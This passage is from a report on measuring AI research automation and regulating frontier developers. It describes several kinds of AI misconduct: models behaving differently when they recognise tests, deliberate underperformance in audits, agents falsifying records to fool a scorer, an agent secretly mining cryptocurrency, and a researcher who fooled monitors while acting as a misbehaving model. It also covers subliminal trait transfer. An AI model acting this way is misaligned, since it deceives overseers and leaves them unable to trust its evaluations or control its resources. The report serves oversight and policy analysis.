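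All of these calculations assume that a model treats a test like any other conversation. Developers already have reason to doubt this. Jiralerspong and Bricken mention that Anthropic used model diffing to track how Claude Sonnet 4.5 came to recognise tests during its training.

Suppose the new version flatters 3% of real users but only 2%, the old version's rate, when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of the test prompts, its measured rate is 2.2%, and detecting the rise takes about 81,000 replies per version, compared with 3,800 if it recognises none. If it recognises all of them, the test can't detect the rise with any number of replies.

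Some models may also hide an ability. Kocher and colleagues describe an exercise in which auditors examined five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tasks. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes retraining a model slightly to make hidden behaviour more noticeable. The method distinguished models with a hidden behaviour from otherwise identical ones, which two existing techniques had failed to do.

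The most direct remedy is to compare the replies that real users receive in an A/B test, since those conversations are not staged. But some people then use the new version before anyone knows what is wrong with it, so the company should run its other tests first and start with a small group.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A developer who tries to trace an unchosen trait to its source may find no examples of it in the training data. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a model acquires another model's trait from data that seem unrelated to the trait.

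Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They filtered out every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators. They then trained a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers and asked it about its favourite animal. When they had instructed the teacher to love wolves, the share of the student's replies that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% under the model's default instructions.

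Training on any numbers might change a model's preferences, so researchers also train control students on numbers from a teacher without the preference being studied. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that long training on numbers damaged both groups' language skills to a similar degree, but the control students did not acquire the preference.

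Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models whose training had begun from different random parameters. They argued that when teacher and student start out the same, learning to imitate the teacher's output on any subject also moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced most of the effect to a single direction in the model's internal activity. Instructing the teacher to love an animal shifts its activity in that direction, which slightly alters the numbers it writes. A student that learns to write similar numbers acquires nearly the same shift, and with it the preference for that animal. Different models represent concepts in different directions, so a student is much less likely to pick up the preference from another model's numbers.

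Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues consider it fragile. In their experiments, it depended on the size of the adapter they trained, disappeared when they retrained all of the model's parameters, and usually weakened or vanished if the instructions during testing differed from those used in training. Blank and colleagues also saw it only when they trained adapters. But Tang and colleagues produced it by retraining all the parameters of a much smaller model (160 million parameters rather than several billion). Differences in models and training settings may explain the conflicting results.

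Tang and colleagues also showed that a preference can pass from teacher to student without a shared starting model, although sharing one makes a great difference. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than every control student, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their starting parameters and the order of their training data, 19% did so, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

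In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model passed a trait to another model through reinforcement learning scores rather than text, though this worked for only some combinations of traits and models. A trait may also change slightly as it passes between models. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that student models tend to become fonder of the teacher's favourite animal, city or colour and of similar ones, so an investigator who looks only for an exact match could miss the connection.

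These findings make inheritance harder to trace, because an unwanted trait can come from a model that only wrote training data or scored answers, and so is missing from the family tree. Filtering the data for a telltale word, as OpenAI did with creature words, may not remove the trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal transfer in all eight new tasks tested and offers a method for detecting and blocking it that did not harm performance on those tasks.

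A developer can test a suspected teacher by repeating the experiment, including the control students, with its own models. To know which teachers to test, it would need a record of every model that generated data or scores for each training run, and of the starting model each of those models was trained from. It should first test teachers that share the student's starting model, since they pass on traits most strongly. At a large AI company, these will often be earlier versions of its own models.

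## Who can require or verify the figures

A developer that records which models wrote its training data has no general duty to show that record to anyone. Most of the figures on AI research automation became public because a company published them or gave an outsider access. A few laws now require some disclosure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first to deal with the most powerful models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

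### What California requires

SB 53 covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires these companies to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The framework must cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. When a company releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and how far outsiders took part in them.

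A developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only internally. It must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request. The exemption from publishing reports can cover a company's newest models. METR's November study of Anthropic included three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express.

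Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. Four kinds of event count:

1. Someone gains access to a model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
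4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit such behaviour do not count.

The break-in at Hugging Face probably falls outside the first three, since it caused no known injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage. The fourth could apply, because agents falsified some records and OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking rather than deception. But the agents seem to have been trying to fool an automatic scorer, and OpenAI could argue that the incident had not raised the risk of a catastrophe. An agent that quietly mined cryptocurrency, as ROME did, might not trigger a report either.

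| Indicator | Nearest duty in SB 53 | What a developer can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions handed to AI | Summaries of risk from internal use | The share of training and release decisions that AI made |
| Computing power that agents direct | Incident reports | Budgets that agents allocate, and processors they take without causing injury or deceiving the developer |
| Lineages without an accountable developer | A way to contact the developer, in each transparency report | Whether anyone still answers, and who is responsible for the model's descendants |
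| Unchosen traits | Summaries of risk assessments for each new model | Habits such as flattery, and comparisons with the previous version |

The bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures, according to a California State Assembly analysis. One company could send the emergency office a full log of who chose its training runs, another could send a one-paragraph assurance, and both might comply.

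The gap is widest for lineages. The law covers a developer only if that developer itself used, or intends to use, enough computing. If a company trains a model with $2\times10^{26}$ calculations and releases the parameters, a hospital that fine-tunes the model with a ten-thousandth as much computing appears to fall outside the law, even though its version may be about as capable as the original. The small models in Anthropic's replication tests are also below the threshold. The law encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving such models but does not require it.

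California's Attorney General can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith, and it protects employees who report violations. These protections may deter misreporting more than the fines do, because an employee is more likely than a state official to know that a figure is wrong.

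### Europe, other states and the White House

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators more power to examine models themselves. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must evaluate them and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models or appoint experts to test them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Amendments that took effect in July postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk systems.

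The Commission could use these powers to ask for training plans or approval records if it needed them to check compliance. The Act does not require a company to count AI's share of decisions, so the records might not exist. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also cover descendants of existing models. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies a model counts as a provider in its own right if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Hardly any fine-tuned model on Hugging Face would come close to that threshold.

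New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Illinois' SB 315 adds audits from 2028. If the auditors check only that a company followed its own safety framework, a company whose framework never mentions AI's share of decisions could pass without measuring it.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and a company that dislikes the auditors' findings can leave without penalty. It could still be useful if the auditors examine approval records and publish what they find.

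### What outside evaluators have seen

Evaluators working with a company's consent have seen far more than the summaries California collects. In late 2025, METR (2025) planned to assess each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and to combine the results into public assessments of the industry. It published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how they used those models.

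METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running against a determined effort to shut it down. This is some evidence that, early in 2026, a company that was already looking could have found any large amount of computing its agents had taken. However, OpenAI took weeks that summer to connect the warnings about its own agents.

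METR also tested the monitoring systems that produce some of the companies' figures. One of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, and current models have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring and also found new weaknesses. A company's count of blocked actions is hard to interpret without tests like these, because a monitor that misses most misbehaviour produces a low count.

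Reviewers can also find simpler mistakes. METR (2026) examined how Anthropic's February risk report covered automated research and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR also considered the survey too small and its questions too coarse. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since.

Outside reviewers who are given access to a company's figures may not be able to publish them. Infobae reports that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the November study. Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, among other parts, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Readers therefore can't examine METR's reasons for seeing no major bottleneck. METR could still publish an overall judgement. It compared the public and private versions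 of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

In September, Anthropic committed to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. In a statement that ETV Bharat reprinted, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described this commitment as separate from METR's study. An embedded evaluator could watch people and agents make decisions, including which candidates they reject, while a visitor who arrives months later has to rely on whatever records the company kept. How much the public learns will depend on whether the evaluators can publish figures that the company would prefer to withhold.

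### Reasons to report too much or too little

A company can gain from reporting either a high or a low figure. A high figure makes its models look powerful to investors and customers, while a low one may keep regulators away or keep the company below a threshold in its own safety policy. Anthropic had both motives in 2026, when it was preparing to sell shares and its policy attached consequences to a doubling of the pace of research. Its August risk report, which put the speed-up below twofold, also credited Claude with a "large majority" of the merged code, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Both statements may have been accurate, since a company with several measures can seem more or less automated depending on which ones it reports.

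Chan and colleagues find that a single measure can give a company opposing motives. If AI alone outperforms mixed teams of people and AI, the result may alarm the public. If the mixed teams do much better, the result may undermine the company's advertising for its agents. They also expect selective reporting. Suppose five companies catch 90%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 30% of staged sabotage attempts, and only the best two publish. The published average is 85%, while the average across all five is 60%.

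Comparing companies by the number of incidents they report can penalise those that look hardest. If one company has 50 incidents and detects 80% of them, it reports 40. If another has 200 and detects 10%, it reports 20 and appears safer. Dividing each count by the detection rate from staged tests would recover the true totals only if real incidents are as easy to detect as staged ones.

### Proposed remedies

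Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with only industry-wide totals made public. They suggest starting with AI's role in high-stakes decisions, AI attempts to subvert research, how computing power is divided, and the share of research spending that goes to capital. California's emergency office already has a confidential channel that could carry such figures. Companies would get little advertising value from reporting a high figure confidentially, but a company that expects new rules would still have a reason to report a low one.

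Totals protect companies' secrets less well when few companies contribute. With two, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. An average can also hide the company that matters most. If AI makes 10% of the high-stakes decisions at four companies and 60% at a fifth, the unweighted average is 20%. Publishing the highest figure without naming the company would reveal the outlier, but rivals might guess which company it was. California's anonymised yearly report on incidents, due from 2027, will have the same problem.

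Fixed definitions would make it harder for developers to choose a flattering measure. Epoch AI hopes its task list will give developers a common vocabulary for their published reports. In March 2025, METR asked the US government to lead work on formal standards for how and when developers measure automated AI research. Besides a shared task list, a standard would have to specify what to count and how to weight each item, because Anthropic and OpenAI both drew on Epoch AI's work and still produced figures that nobody can compare.

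An outside auditor can check for false entries by sampling the log at random. Suppose a company logs 2,000 decisions in a quarter and wrongly credits people with 5% of them. An auditor who picks 60 entries at random has about a 95% chance of including at least one false entry, whereas a company that chose the 60 itself could show only accurate ones. Estimating AI's share of all the decisions to within five percentage points would take about 320 entries. Sampling can't find decisions that nobody logged, so the auditor should also compare the log with a separate record, such as computing bills. The company would need to explain a large training run that appears in the bills but not in the log.

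### Cost and trade secrets

One auditor would need eight weeks to check 320 decisions at an hour each. A company with $500 million in revenue can afford that, but a start-up might struggle. The California Legislature declared in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Other measures cost more. For instance, a system that detects real attempts at subversion could take significant engineering work and computing power. Cost is therefore a good reason to begin with records that companies already keep, such as agents' permissions.

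Trade secrecy is a harder objection to answer. McCandlish defended the redactions partly on safety grounds, arguing that rivals who learned how to go faster would worsen the risks that concern METR. An auditor can often protect secrets by confirming a figure without publishing the details behind it. It could confirm, for example, that Claude leads 26% of the work without naming any of the tasks. But readers then have to trust the auditor, and some summary figures are themselves sensitive. KSL reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates of acceleration.

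SB 53 offers a partial solution. A developer may redact trade secrets from the documents it publishes under the law, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Evaluators could ask for the same terms in their contracts, so that an investigator could later check whether a company had removed trade secrets or embarrassing results.

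Evaluators can also leak secrets by accident. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for public models and later probed METR's systems, though it believed they had not reached anything sensitive. Evaluators could reduce this risk by examining records on the company's own machines and taking away only the totals.

Outside evaluators still need a company's invitation. METR takes no payment for its assessments, and donors had committed around $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026. But METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that companies supply access and tokens, and a company unhappy with a finding could stop supplying them. A company's own governing bodies might not ask for an outside review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, had the authority to request one for the August risk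 report but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR later reviewed parts of that report anyway. A legal right of access, like the European Commission's, would let a regulator keep checking even if a company stopped inviting evaluators.
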